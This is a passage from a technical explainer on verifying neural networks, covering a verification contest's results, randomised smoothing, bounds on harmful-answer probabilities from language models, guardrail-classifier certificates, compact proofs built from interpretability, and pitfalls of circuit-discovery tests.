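| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | 59.0% | 0 |
| CORA | 1,055.5 | 878 | 898 | 52.7% | 1 |
| Bright | 1,000.5 | 1,026 | 1,022 | 60.7% | 0 |
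| n2v | 984.5 | 632 | 1,045 | 49.7% | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 46.0% | 14 |
| ACT | 650.3 | 799 | 759 | 46.2% | 10 |
| nnenum | 489.3 | 683 | 695 | 40.9% | 58 |
| SobolBox | 450.8 | 204 | 355 | 16.6% | 2 |
| Agate | 0 | 254 | 0 | 7.5% | 955 |

SuperSimple runs only a counterexample search followed by CROWN and α-CROWN, with no splitting, so comparing it with the winner shows how much splitting contributes. It found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27% as many proofs. The comparison is somewhat unfair to simple methods because the designers of several benchmarks had removed the claims that plain CROWN could prove.

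Vibecheck came second. Its two developers built it in two months by directing Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, and the organisers found no errors in its main-track answers.

Early verifiers took from seconds to days to check each claim about the aircraft collision-avoidance networks, and sometimes did not finish. In the 2026 contest, three tools settled all 186 claims within a limit of 116 seconds per claim. Four tools also solved all 100 instances in a benchmark built from 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables, even though the problem is hard in the worst case.

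The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 claims about the largest network, the image classifier with 138 million parameters. (The contest report's overview table places this benchmark in a secondary track, but the results count it in the main one.) On the two small vision transformers, which have at most 76,000 parameters, α,β-CROWN proved only 123 of 200 claims, even though the designers had already made the transformers easier to verify by replacing layer normalisation with a simpler operation. These transformers classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly.

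#### Errors and unchecked proofs

The error counts combine wrong verdicts with missing or invalid counterexamples. Agate's 955 errors were largely due to a late bug that corrupted the counterexamples it wrote out. Most of NeuralSAT's errors came from a single benchmark, on which it scored 0 despite solving 89% of the instances. α,β-CROWN's one error came from a benchmark that its own team designed with counterexamples hidden from standard search methods.

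Proofs are harder to check than counterexamples because the contest doesn't require tools to supply proofs in a checkable form. A false "proven" usually goes undetected unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. ACT, for example, reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer claims, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. Those answers may be correct, but they are hard to check this way because the benchmark's designers had removed nearly all the claims for which they could find a counterexample.

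SobolBox samples inputs, searches near the highest and lowest outputs it finds, and reports a claim as proven if those outputs are acceptable. Its developer describes these verdicts as unsound, yet the contest organisers counted only two errors against it. A low error count in the contest therefore doesn't show that a tool's verdicts are proofs rather than good guesses. Ladner and colleagues name compulsory proofs as a longer-term goal. These would be full certificates, which a separate checker could confirm without relying on the verifier.

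### Local and global properties

Most of the contest's claims about image classifiers are local, covering only a small ball around one image. Verifying them for a whole test set gives the network's certified accuracy, the share of test images that it classifies correctly with a proof that no change within the ball alters the answer. One contest entrant, Konstantin Kaulen, trained six classifiers to be easy to verify and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each. One of them, trained on small colour photographs, had an ordinary accuracy of 83.5% and a certified accuracy of 66.0% for changes of up to 2 brightness levels out of 255 per pixel value. Another network of the same design had an ordinary accuracy of 57.2% and a certified accuracy of 35.5% for changes of up to 8 levels.

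Certified accuracy is measured on a test set. If new images come from the same distribution, about 66% of them should also have certifiable answers, but the figure can't be used to tell which ones. A user can run the verifier on a new image to learn whether the answer stays the same for nearby inputs, but can't tell from this whether the answer is right without the correct label.

A global property covers every input a system could receive, or at least a large part of its domain. In one contest benchmark, the input region is the whole state space of a control task, and the property to verify is that a learned safety condition, once satisfied, stays satisfied as the system moves. Three tools settled all 12 instances, proving six and finding counterexamples to the other six. These networks have two to six inputs and at most about 4,000 parameters. The collision-avoidance claims also cover wide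 ranges of aircraft positions and speeds, for networks with only five inputs.

Global claims are feasible in these cases because the inputs are few and physically meaningful, so engineers can state sensible limits for each. Neither condition holds for photographs or text. Some claims compare two networks over a region, and verifying that a circuit matches the full model requires a claim of this kind.

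### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives local guarantees for much larger networks by changing the classifier instead of analysing its weights. The new function, called the smoothed classifier, returns the answer that the original classifier is most likely to give when normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ is added to every coordinate of the input. The user estimates this answer by running the original classifier on many noisy copies of the input and taking the most common result.

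Suppose the top class has probability p > 1/2 under the noise. Shifting the input by a distance r shifts the cloud of noisy copies by the same distance, and the two clouds overlap heavily if r is small compared with σ. In the worst case, the probability of the top class falls to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. This stays above 1/2 as long as r is less than the certified radius

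R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

The distance is Euclidean, the square root of the sum of squared changes. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in 2019 that p alone cannot guarantee a larger radius.

The exact value of p is unknown, so the user estimates a lower limit by sampling. Suppose σ is 0.5, pixel values run from 0 to 1, and all of 1,000 noisy copies receive the same answer. Then, with 99.9% confidence, p is at least 0.9931, which gives a radius R of about 1.23. If 100,000 copies all received the same answer, R would rise only to about 1.9.

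The certificate therefore has a confidence level. At 99.9%, up to about one in 1,000 certificates could be wrong on average. The certificate also covers only the smoothed classifier, so a developer who deploys the original network loses the guarantee. Each smoothed prediction requires running the network many times, and the network usually needs training on noisy inputs to remain accurate.

A radius of 1.23 allows one pixel value to change completely, but if the change is spread evenly over an image with 150,528 values, each can change by only 0.0032, which is less than one brightness level out of 255.

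### Bounding the probability of a bad answer from a language model

Text has no natural equivalent of a small change in brightness, and linear bounds become very loose over many layers of attention. Researchers working on language models have therefore chosen other domains to verify.

*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) computes lower and upper limits on the probability that a model gives an acceptable answer to a fixed prompt. It applies branch and bound to the possible answers, using an oracle, a program supplied by the user that classifies each complete answer as acceptable or not.

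The search starts from the empty answer. Running the model once gives the probability of every possible next token, and multiplying these probabilities along a sequence gives the probability of the whole sequence. At each step, BEAVER takes the most probable unresolved sequence. If the sequence is unfinished, BEAVER extends it. Otherwise, BEAVER checks it with the oracle.

Suppose finished answers judged acceptable have a total probability of 0.55 and those judged unacceptable 0.25. Unresolved sequences account for the remaining 0.20, so the true probability of an acceptable answer lies between 0.55 and 0.75. Wadhwa and colleagues call a prompt risky if this probability is below 0.9 and safe otherwise. Even the upper bound of 0.75 is below 0.9, so this prompt is certainly risky despite the unresolved sequences.

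The search can stop when no unresolved sequence has a probability above a chosen tolerance. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no other search order reaches this point with fewer runs of the model. A sequence is never more probable than its beginning, so every method must extend all the unfinished sequences above the tolerance, and BEAVER extends only those.

The tolerance applies to each sequence separately, so the combined probability of many improbable sequences can far exceed it. In the tests for toxic language, the tolerance was 0.001, but the lower and upper bounds for Qwen3-4B averaged 0.684 and 0.908, which leaves 22% of the probability unresolved.

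#### Tests on five models

The revised paper tests five open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. Each of the three tasks has 300 prompts, which combine ordinary requests with system prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour. An answer fails the privacy task if it contains an email address from a leaked company archive, the programming task if it matches a rule for insecure code, and the toxicity task if a separate classifier gives it a high enough score.

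| Model | Toxicity: risky / safe / undecided | Insecure code: risky / safe / undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54 / 142 / 104 | 103 / 54 / 143 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 281 / 1 / 18 | 117 / 59 / 124 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 262 / 0 / 38 | 120 / 19 / 161 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 93 / 74 / 133 | 97 / 57 / 146 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 279 / 1 / 20 | 155 / 25 / 120 |

Verifying a prompt took about two minutes. On toxicity, BEAVER certified 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a method based on sampled answers, with fewer than a quarter of the model runs. However, that method counted only the probability of the distinct answers it had drawn and made no statistical inference from them. If most answers to a prompt are toxic, ordinary statistics can show with much less computation that the prompt is risky. For example, if at most 10% of answers were toxic, the chance of drawing three or more toxic answers in five would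 be below 1%. BEAVER's result is certain for the one prompt it verifies, without that small chance of error.

Wadhwa and colleagues treat the 300 prompts as a random sample from a larger collection so that they can make a claim about untested prompts. With 95% confidence, at least 42% of the privacy prompts in the collection are risky for each model. (The paper's introduction gives this figure for all three tasks, but the figures in the results are lower for the other two, such as 27% for insecure code.) This statistical guarantee covers only that collection of adversarial prompts.

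BEAVER was also applied to two reasoning models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. For each of 50 chains per prompt, it bounded the probability of an acceptable final answer given that chain. Among chains whose draft code passed the security rules, BEAVER still certified the final answer as risky in 22% of cases for one model and 49% for the other. Someone who checked only the reasoning would miss these failures.

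The answers in these tests were at most 16 or 32 tokens long. Longer answers have many more possible continuations, each less probable, and Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge that the search grows explosively with length. The bounds apply only to sampling at temperature 1, which uses the model's probabilities unchanged. They also depend on the oracle, which in the toxicity task is another neural network, so its mistakes become part of the specification.

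### Certificates for guardrail classifiers

A guardrail classifier screens a chatbot's prompts or answers for harmful content. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) tried to prove that such classifiers flag every input in a harmful region. They trained three classifiers, based on the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, and tested them on toxic text.

Kezins and colleagues define the region inside the network. The transformer turns a prompt into a vector, and a final step, the classification head, converts a weighted sum of the vector's coordinates into a score between 0 and 1. The researchers collected the vectors for 10,000 toxic prompts, enclosed them in a box aligned with the directions in which the vectors vary most, and checked whether every point in the box scores above the threshold for "harmful".

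This check uses interval arithmetic, which is exact here because each coordinate appears only once in the sum. It takes time proportional to the number of coordinates, regardless of the transformer's size.

Every test returned a counterexample for every classifier, whether the region was one large box or several smaller ones. Verification of the single box could not have succeeded, because some of the toxic prompts used to build it scored between 0.002 and 0.070, far below every threshold, and any box that contains the vector of a misclassified prompt contains a counterexample. Running the classifiers on the prompts would have given the same result. The other points in the box may not correspond to any text, and the method cannot turn a counterexample back into a prompt.

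Even a successful proof would have left out many new inputs. Kezins and colleagues built the box for the Llama classifier from 9,900 toxic prompts, and it contained the vectors of only 23 of 100 further toxic prompts. Some of this loss is hard to avoid because the vectors have 4,096 coordinates. In any given coordinate, a new point from the same distribution has about a 1 in 5,000 chance of falling outside the range of the 9,900 earlier ones. If the coordinates were independent, more than half of all new points would fall outside the box in at least one of them.

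They also fitted a mixture of normal distributions to the vectors and calculated the share of it that scores above the threshold, which was 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. These figures are exact for the fitted distribution, but that distribution may not match real prompts. In an ordinary test on 100 toxic prompts, the Llama classifier caught all of them and the BERT classifier caught 86. Lowering the threshold raised BERT's figure to 100%, but the classifier then flagged 59 of 100 harmless texts.

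The proofs cover only the classification head. Nearly all the processing that distinguishes harmful text from harmless text happens in the transformer, and the method does not limit which vectors the transformer produces for a new prompt.

### Checking every decision in a small world

In *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) use a language model to control an agent in a simulated environment that is small enough to enumerate and has fully specified rules and probabilities. At each step, the model receives a description of the current state, without any history, and outputs an action.

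The software starts from the initial state, queries the model for an action, and works out which states could follow. It repeats this for every new state until none remain. This produces a complete map of the agent's possible behaviour, from which a program called Storm computes the exact probability of an event such as running out of fuel. Fixed random seeds ensure that the model always returns the same output for the same prompt.

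The three environments are an icy grid with holes, a taxi with limited fuel, and a simple stock market. Four of the grid's 16 cells are holes and one is the goal, so the model has to answer at most 11 different prompts. The models came from the Gemma, Llama, DeepSeek and Mistral families, and they generally performed worse than controllers trained by reinforcement learning.

The method works for a model of any size because it never examines the weights, but it provides no information about prompts it has not run. Changing the wording or the seed, or letting the model see earlier steps, would require a new analysis. Unlike separate tests of the model, the enumeration combines the individual answers into the probability of failure over a whole run.

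### How to read a certificate

The contest labels a claim "unsat" if it is proven, because no input satisfies the conditions for a violation, and "sat" if it is refuted. "Sat" therefore means that the network violates its specification, not that it satisfies it.

The size of the region is easier to judge in physical units. One contest benchmark covers movements of a robot's camera between images, including shifts of 0.01 millimetres and rotations of 0.00025 degrees. The winning tool proved 93 of the 100 claims and refuted six, so some answers change even at this scale. A proof for such a region gives little assurance about the network's behaviour when the robot moves across a room.

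Some regions are larger but depend on a second network. Another benchmark combines a system that estimates the distance to a car with an image generator that has five inputs, one for the distance and four for the surroundings. A proof then covers every image the generator can produce within the chosen input ranges, but it applies to real camera images only to the extent that the generator can reproduce them.

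A benchmark for text classifiers has a similar gap. Each region is a box around the vectors for a sentence and its paraphrases. The winning tool proved 418 of the 1,080 claims and refuted the other 662. However, a paraphrase nobody generated may lie outside the box, and a counterexample inside it may not correspond to any sentence.

Any table of results should list time-outs in a separate column. For the classifier with a certified accuracy of 66.0%, verification timed out on another 6.6% of the test images, so the share of images on which it is both correct and robust lies between 66.0% and 72.6%. A wider version had a certified accuracy of only 60.3%, but 14.3% of its images timed out, so its share lies between 60.3% and 74.6%, and it may be the more robust of the two.

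A verifier may return "unknown" because its limits are loose, as they were for y ≤ 0.6, or because it failed to find a counterexample that exists, so the result is not evidence for or against the claim. How often verifiers return "unknown" depends heavily on how the test problems were chosen. α,β-CROWN solved 93.8% of problems that contest participants had selected, often after removing the easiest, so that figure is not the probability that a verifier will settle a question about some other network.

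## Turning an explanation of a network into a short proof

The verifiers described so far apply the same bounding rules to every network of a given design. Someone who understands how a particular network does its task can sometimes use that knowledge to write a much shorter proof about it. Gross and colleagues developed this approach on the small transformers that pick the largest of four numbers. Their "compact proofs" establish bounds on a network's performance and are much shorter than a check of every input.

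### The two parts of the proof

The first part, C, is a program that takes a network's weights and computes a number. The second part, Q, is a mathematical argument that this number never exceeds the expected score of any network M′ of the given design:

C(M′) ≤ E[f(l, M′(t))]

To get a bound for a particular network M, we run C on its weights. The result, b = C(M), is the proven lower bound. The complete proof consists of Q and a record of every step of the run.

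Q has to hold even for networks that work nothing like the explanation. The explanation guides the design of C, but Q does not depend on the explanation being true. If a network departs from the explanation, C returns a lower number, perhaps 0, which is still a valid bound.

The record of the run is far longer than Q, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in C. They measure its tightness by dividing b by the network's true score, so a perfectly tight proof gets 1.

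Shortening the proof means leaving parts of the network out of the calculation. In place of a component's actual activity, C uses whatever value would hurt performance most, which Gross and colleagues call pessimal ablation. A proof can't use zero or a typical value, as an ordinary ablation does. If a component adds between −1 and 2 to the score of a wrong answer, C counts it as adding 2 on every input. If the right answer still scores highest, it will do so whatever the component actually adds.

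Another measure, unexplained dimensionality, counts the numbers that C must compute and check one by one because the explanation describes no pattern in them. A table that assigns two numbers to each of 64 tokens has 128 unexplained dimensions. The brute-force proof runs the network on every input, so it treats the whole network as one table with 64 scores for each of 16,777,216 sequences, or about 2³⁰ unexplained dimensions.

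### How the networks find the largest number

Each network has only about 8,300 weights, in one layer with a single attention head and no feed-forward block. It gives a score to each possible answer, which can be any whole number from 0 to 63. Gross and colleagues trained the 151 networks from different random seeds, each on fewer than 2.5% of the possible sequences.

In such a simple transformer, the weights reduce to a few tables that describe the whole computation. The QK circuit determines how strongly the last position attends to each number in the sequence. The OV circuit determines how attending to a number changes the score of each answer. The last number also affects the scores through a direct path that bypasses the attention head.

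Gross and colleagues worked out an explanation on one network and confirmed it with measurements on all 151. The head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. On average, raising a number by 1 multiplies its share of attention by about 3.4 relative to the others, almost regardless of the last number. Attending to a number raises that number's score more than any other number's, except for numbers up to about 6. This exception matters only when all four numbers are that small, which happens in about one sequence in 7,000. The order of the numbers and the direct path have little effect.

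In the sequence 10, 60, 3, 55, the 60 gets about 480 times as much attention as the 55, so the head copies 60. Near-ties are harder. In the sequence 59, 60, 59, 59, the 60 gets only slightly more than half the attention.

### Three proofs of different lengths

The table gives averages over the 151 networks. "Cubic" means that the number of operations grows with the cube of the vocabulary size.

| Proof | Operations | Proven accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
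|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 0.9992 | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 0.9531 | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 0.702 | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic without the mean+diff refinement | 2²¹ | 0.349 | 2¹³ |

#### Pure sequences

The cubic proof checks only pure sequences, which contain at most three different numbers: the maximum, the last number and one other. To see why this is enough, fix a wrong answer. For each position i, let wᵢ be the attention weight before the weights are scaled to add up to 1. Let gᵢ be the amount by which the number at that position raises the wrong answer's score above the right one's, including the contribution of the direct path. The network prefers the right answer exactly when

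Σ wᵢgᵢ < 0

In 10, 60, 3, 55, the 10 and the 3 contribute separate terms to this sum. If the 10 contributes the larger term, replacing the 3 with another 10 cannot lower the sum, so if the network is right on 10, 60, 10, 55, it is also right on the original sequence. If the 3 contributes the larger term, the same reasoning applies to 3, 60, 3, 55. Which number contributes the larger term may differ from one wrong answer to the next, so C requires the network to be right on both 10, 60, 10, 55 and 3, 60, 3, 55.

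A number's position changes these terms slightly, so C assumes the worst order. It then checks at most 87,360 combinations of maximum, last number and third number, each with a few possible copy counts. C computes the tables once at the start, so each check takes few operations.

The proven accuracy falls from 99.92% to 95.31% because C is too strict. If the network fails on one pure sequence in its worst order, C counts every sequence that depends on that check as wrong, although the network may get most of them right.

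#### Avoiding the third number

The sub-cubic proof never handles three numbers at once. It relies on numbers much smaller than the maximum receiving so little attention that it hardly matters which of them is present. C chooses a gap and treats all numbers at least that far below the maximum as one imaginary number. This number combines the attention weight that draws the most attention away from the maximum with the most harmful effect on the scores found among them.

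C counts a sequence as wrong if it contains a number that is below the maximum by less than the gap. With a gap of 3 in every case, C could certify at most 88% of sequences, even for a perfect network, because the rest contain a number one or two below the maximum. C can use different gaps for different cases.

C also takes worst cases separately for parts of the network that depend on the same number or the same wrong answer. As with interval arithmetic, this can combine extremes that never occur together. Suppose the direct path adds 10 to the score of wrong answer A and subtracts 10 from that of wrong answer B, give or take 1 depending on the last number, and the attention head does the reverse, give or take 1 depending on the maximum. Neither wrong answer can gain more than 2 in total, but adding the separate worst cases of 11 each gives 22. The mean+diff refinement recovers some of the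 lost precision.

The refinement first adds the direct path's average effect on each answer to the head's effect, which gives at most 1. It then adds the direct path's largest deviation from its average, also 1, for a total of at most 2. This works because the direct path's effect barely depends on the last number, as studying the weights showed. Using the refinement at suitable points doubled the average bound from 0.349 to 0.702 with about the same number of operations.

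#### Longer sequences

Brute force is feasible for four numbers, but for 20 numbers there are about 10³⁶ sequences. Gross and colleagues estimate that checking them all would take 2¹⁴⁸ operations, about 2⁷⁰ times the computation used to train GPT-3. Their cubic proof took less than two minutes and gave an average bound of 88.4%, compared with 91.4% for ten numbers.

The true accuracy for 20 numbers is about 99.5%, estimated from random samples. Sampling takes less compute than the proof and gives a figure closer to the truth, with a small chance of error. C checks the inputs in groups and accepts a group only after proving that the network is right on every sequence in it. Unlike sampling, the proof therefore gives a worst-case guarantee for the accepted 88%, and a user can look up whether a new sequence is among them.

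### Small errors that compound

Gross and colleagues identify what they call structureless error as the main obstacle to shorter proofs. The 990 small weights in the earlier single-unit example caused the same problem, because their effects usually cancel but a worst-case proof has to assume they add up.

Across a whole network, this can make the bound vacuous. Suppose the right answer leads by 1 on every input if we ignore 20 unexplained components, each of which adds or subtracts 0.1. If the signs are random and independent, the right answer still leads on about 98% of inputs. Pessimal ablation subtracts 0.1 for all 20, so the right answer trails by 1 on every input and the proven accuracy is 0.

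The problem gets worse when one component feeds into the next. Suppose one step multiplies the first of two coordinates by 4 and the second by 0.1, and the next step multiplies the first by 0.1 and the second by 4. Together they multiply both coordinates by 0.4. A proof that uses only the largest multiplier of each step has to allow for 4 × 4 = 16, which is 40 times the true value. Multiplying the two steps' matrices together would avoid this, but for large matrices it would use much of the computation the proof is supposed to save.

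Gross and colleagues tried to shorten the part of the proof about attention. The table of attention scores is a product of four matrices, and nearly all of it follows one simple pattern: larger numbers get more attention. They separated the strongest patterns in each matrix from the remainder and looked for a way to bound the effect of the remainders with little computation.

In the most closely studied network, multiplying out the four remainders shows that they shift the attention score of one number relative to another by less than 1.85. Raising a number by 1 adds about 7 to its score, so the remainders are harmless. Bounding each remainder separately by the most it can stretch a vector, then multiplying the four results, gives a limit of 43, or about six steps between numbers. A method whose computation grows only in proportion to the number of weights gives 97, or about 14 steps. The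 Frobenius norm, a cruder measure of matrix size, gives 2,732, or about 390 steps. There are only 63 steps in total, so using this norm makes the bound useless.

With an allowance of 14 steps, C can verify that the maximum gets the most attention only if every smaller number is at least 15 below it, which is true of only about 37% of random sequences. Proofs of this kind reached an average bound of only 0.316. A compromise that multiplies some of the matrices together reduced the allowance to 5.67 and raised the average bound back to about 0.67.

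Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, understandable reason why noise does not compound across layers. If they are right, better interpretability will not solve this problem. Like ARC, they suggest estimating typical errors instead.

### Networks that combine permutations

Compact proofs have also helped researchers judge between rival explanations of the same networks. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) studies networks that learn to combine two elements of a mathematical group. Its main example is the group of all 120 ways to rearrange five objects. Given two rearrangements, the network must output the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing one after the other, so there are 120 × 120 = 14,400 possible inputs.

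Two earlier papers explained such networks differently. Chughtai and others (2023) argued that the networks represent each rearrangement as a matrix and multiply the matrices. Stander and others (2024) argued that each unit responds to a set of rearrangements called a coset, such as all those that move the first object to the third place, and that the units together rule out wrong answers.

Wu and colleagues found structure that both papers had missed. The matrices act on a small set of vectors only by rearranging them. In the simplest case, the set consists of five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, and the matrices rearrange them just as the group rearranges the five objects.

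If a network uses these vectors in the way they describe, its score for a candidate answer z, given the inputs x and y, depends only on x⁻¹zy⁻¹, which is what remains of z after undoing x and y. When z is the right answer, this is the identity. The right answer therefore leads by the same margin on all 14,400 pairs of inputs, and a single run is enough to measure that margin.

Their version of C works as follows:

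1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly and is as close as possible to the real one.
2. Run it once to find the right answer's lead.
3. For each input, compute an upper limit on how much the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones.
4. Count the inputs for which the lead is larger than this limit. The real network must be right on all of them.

Wu and colleagues applied this to 100 networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs. The proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force. The saving grows with the size of the group, because the proof's computation increases with the square of the number of elements, while brute force increases with the cube.

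The average bound was 50.4%, but about half of the networks had bounds close to 100%, and most of the others had a bound of 0. When Wu and colleagues inspected the networks with poor bounds, they found that 45 networks departed from the explanation in one of two ways, such as lacking units that it requires. The other 55 had an average bound of 91.7%. This higher figure is not an independent test of the explanation, because the search for departures started from the poor bounds.

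A proof based on the coset explanation gave a bound of 0 for every network, even though the units in all the networks responded to cosets as Stander and others had described and had the property that Chughtai and others had noticed. These earlier descriptions were accurate about individual units but did not specify how the units work together, so C had to use the worst case for everything they left out.

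The new explanation also shows why networks learn one type of four-dimensional matrix far more often than another of the same dimension, which was a puzzle in the earlier work. The smallest suitable set of vectors has five members for the common type and ten for the rare one. Each pair of vectors needs its own unit, so the common type needs 25 units and the rare one needs 100.

### Other architectures

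Both sets of proofs depend on a simple architecture. The argument for pure sequences works because the scores are a weighted average plus a fixed term. If a feed-forward block followed the attention head, correct outputs on two pure sequences would no longer guarantee a correct output on a mixture of them.

Gross and colleagues planned to extend the method to one-layer transformers with a feed-forward block, trained on modular addition. Wu and colleagues describe related work by Yip and others (2024), who found that the ReLUs in modular-addition networks approximate an integral, much as thin rectangles approximate the area under a curve. Yip and others used the difference between the integral and its approximation to bound the network's error in linear time.

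Another way to shrink the unexplained part is to change the network. *Fine-tuning neural networks to match their interpretation*, by Jaburi, Mehta, Noubir and Gross, is a paper on this idea that Ayonrinde and Jaburi listed as forthcoming in 2025. As with randomised smoothing, developers would have to deploy the altered network for the proof to apply, which could be worthwhile if it performs almost as well as the original. In the paper where they listed it, Ayonrinde and Jaburi also wrote that nobody knew how to get useful bounds for much larger models, where superposition adds more noise.

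### Bound and length as a grade for explanations

Interpretability researchers have no agreed way to decide which of two explanations is better. Gross and colleagues propose judging explanations partly by the length of the proofs they make possible. A good explanation should make it possible to prove a tighter bound with the same amount of computation, or the same bound with less.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi compared this method with clusters of activations, sparse autoencoders and circuits. They favour it because it measures both accuracy and simplicity, although they fault it for not rewarding explanations that cover several behaviours at once. The method scores explanations but doesn't produce them, so researchers must find them by other means. Jaburi also co-wrote the paper on permutations.

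Proofs cannot always be ranked by the tightness of their bounds and their length, because a proof can be better on one measure and worse on the other. Brute force gives the tightest bound but the longest proof, and it requires no understanding of the network. Across 102 proof strategies, Gross and colleagues found that those using more understanding tended to have worse bounds, because they were also much shorter. The comparison is fairer among proofs of similar length. In one family of proofs that assume a single dominant pattern of attention, networks where that pattern was stronger had tighter bounds. The strength of the pattern accounted for 41% of the variation in bounds between networks.

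A high grade is good evidence that an explanation is true. Because C can never overstate the accuracy, it is hard to get a nearly perfect bound from a false explanation with a fraction of the computation that brute force needs. Ablation tests can be easier to pass. Stander and others used a series of interventions to support the coset explanation. Wu and colleagues repeated them on a network for which that explanation cannot be true, and the results still appeared to support it.

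A low grade is much weaker evidence, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. The grade depends partly on the proof writer's skill, because turning an explanation into C involves many choices about which worst cases to combine. The mean+diff refinement, for example, doubled the bound without changing the overall explanation. A more skilful writer might also have obtained a useful bound from cosets.

Measuring a proof's length by its number of operations is also somewhat arbitrary. Replacing the attention table with a simpler approximation should save work in a large model, but in these small ones it slightly increased the number of operations. The grade also depends on the chosen score. If the score is accuracy, an explanation of how a network gets most answers right may deserve a high grade even if it omits the mechanism behind the network's rare failures.

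### How to judge a compact proof

A bound on accuracy should beat the best trivial rule. Repeating the last of the four numbers is right for 25.8% of sequences. The loosest of the main proof strategies that Gross and colleagues report gives an average bound of 28.3%, so it proves little about the network's skill. For 20 numbers, always answering 63 is right 27% of the time, and the corresponding bound is 32.1%.

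The proven accuracy also assumes that all sequences are equally likely. If real inputs were mostly near-ties, the sub-cubic proof might certify almost none of them. The cubic proof leaves 4.7% of the four-number sequences uncertified, so the error rate would be at most 9.4% if no sequence were more than twice as likely in use as under the uniform distribution. Gross and colleagues point out that C can give each group of inputs a different weight, so the bound is easy to recompute for another known distribution.

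Not every step of the proof has been fully verified. For the sub-cubic program, Gross and colleagues only sketch the argument for Q. They also leave the difference between real numbers and floating-point arithmetic to future work.

The size of the model matters most for anyone hoping to use the method on a deployed system, and computation may not be the only limit. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a cubic proof for a one-layer model would have to consider around 10¹⁴ combinations, which is feasible but would take a lot of computation. The proof would also need an explanation that accounts for nearly everything the network does. In a network with 8,300 weights, small unexplained effects in four matrices were enough to ruin some of the bounds.

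## Checking that a circuit or replacement network still holds on new inputs

A compact proof allows for the parts of a network that its explanation leaves out. Researchers who study larger models have no such proofs, so they test their explanations by running a circuit or a replacement network on a set of examples and comparing its outputs with the full model's. A good match, like a good test score, may not hold when the inputs change.

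### How researchers find a circuit

To search for a circuit, researchers choose a set of examples, such as photographs of crocodiles, and decide what counts as a component, such as an attention head, a single unit or a connection between units. They then either score every component on the examples and keep the highest-scoring fraction, or remove components one by one for as long as the rest still reproduce the behaviour.

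A network with two inputs, x and y, and four hidden units shows what can go wrong:

h₁ = ReLU(x − y)

h₂ = ReLU(y − x)

h₃ = ReLU(x + y)

h₄ = ReLU(x + y − 1)

score = h₁ + h₂ + h₃ − 2h₄

The network answers 1 if the score is above 0.4 and 0 otherwise. When each input is 0 or 1, it computes exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. The score is 2 for (1, 0) and (0, 1), and 0 for (0, 0) and (1, 1).

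Suppose a search sets the units to zero one at a time, from h₁ to h₄, and restores a unit if any of the four answers becomes wrong. It discards h₁ and h₂ and keeps h₃ and h₄. A search that starts with h₃ and h₄ discards those two and keeps h₁ and h₂. Each pair is a circuit with perfect accuracy on the four inputs.

On (0.5, 0.5), the circuit with h₁ and h₂ scores 0, while the one with h₃ and h₄ scores 1, as the full network does. On (0, 0.3), both circuits score 0.3, which gives the answer 0, but the full network scores 0.6, which gives the answer 1. The search discards any unit that isn't needed for the chosen examples, even if that unit changes the answer on other inputs.

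### What the usual tests measure

| Test | What the researcher does | What it measures | Inputs covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablating one component | Replaces its activity and leaves the rest of the network running | Whether the behaviour depends on that component | The examples tried |
| Ablating everything outside the circuit | Replaces all other activity | Whether the circuit is enough by itself | The examples tried, with the replacement values tried |
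| Patching between runs | Copies a component's activity from one run into another | What information the component carries | The pairs of inputs tried |
| Causal scrubbing | Swaps in activity from inputs that the explanation treats as equivalent | Whether performance survives the swaps on average | Random combinations of examples |
| Causal abstraction | Makes matching changes to the network and to a simple model of it | How often the two give the same answer | The inputs and changes tried |

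Ablating one unit at a time can mislead when several units jointly determine the output. In the XOR network, h₄ is the only unit whose removal causes an error on the four inputs, because (1, 1) then scores 2. But the circuit containing only h₁ and h₂ still works, because h₄ matters only when h₃ is present.

The result also depends on the values that replace h₃ and h₄. With both set to zero, the circuit of h₁ and h₂ gets all four inputs right. Setting them to their averages over the four inputs (1 and 0.25) always adds 0.5 to the score, so the network answers 1 every time and is right on half the inputs. If h₃ and h₄ instead take the values they had on a randomly chosen input, the accuracy is 75%.

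*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* reports the common criticism that replacing a component's output with zero is arbitrary, since the component may never output zero in normal use. Averages and resampled values are more realistic, but they still come from a finite set of examples.

Researchers at Redwood Research introduced causal scrubbing in 2022 as a stricter test. The explanation has to specify which inputs are interchangeable for each component. If the explanation is that h₃ and h₄ are irrelevant, the test may take their values from any input. Accuracy then falls to 75%, which counts against the explanation even though the same circuit passed when h₃ and h₄ were set to zero. A better explanation is that each pair, h₁ with h₂ and h₃ with h₄, contributes the XOR of the inputs. The test may then swap values only between inputs with the same XOR, and every answer stays right. Causal scrubbing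 usually compares average performance, so gains on some inputs can hide losses on others.

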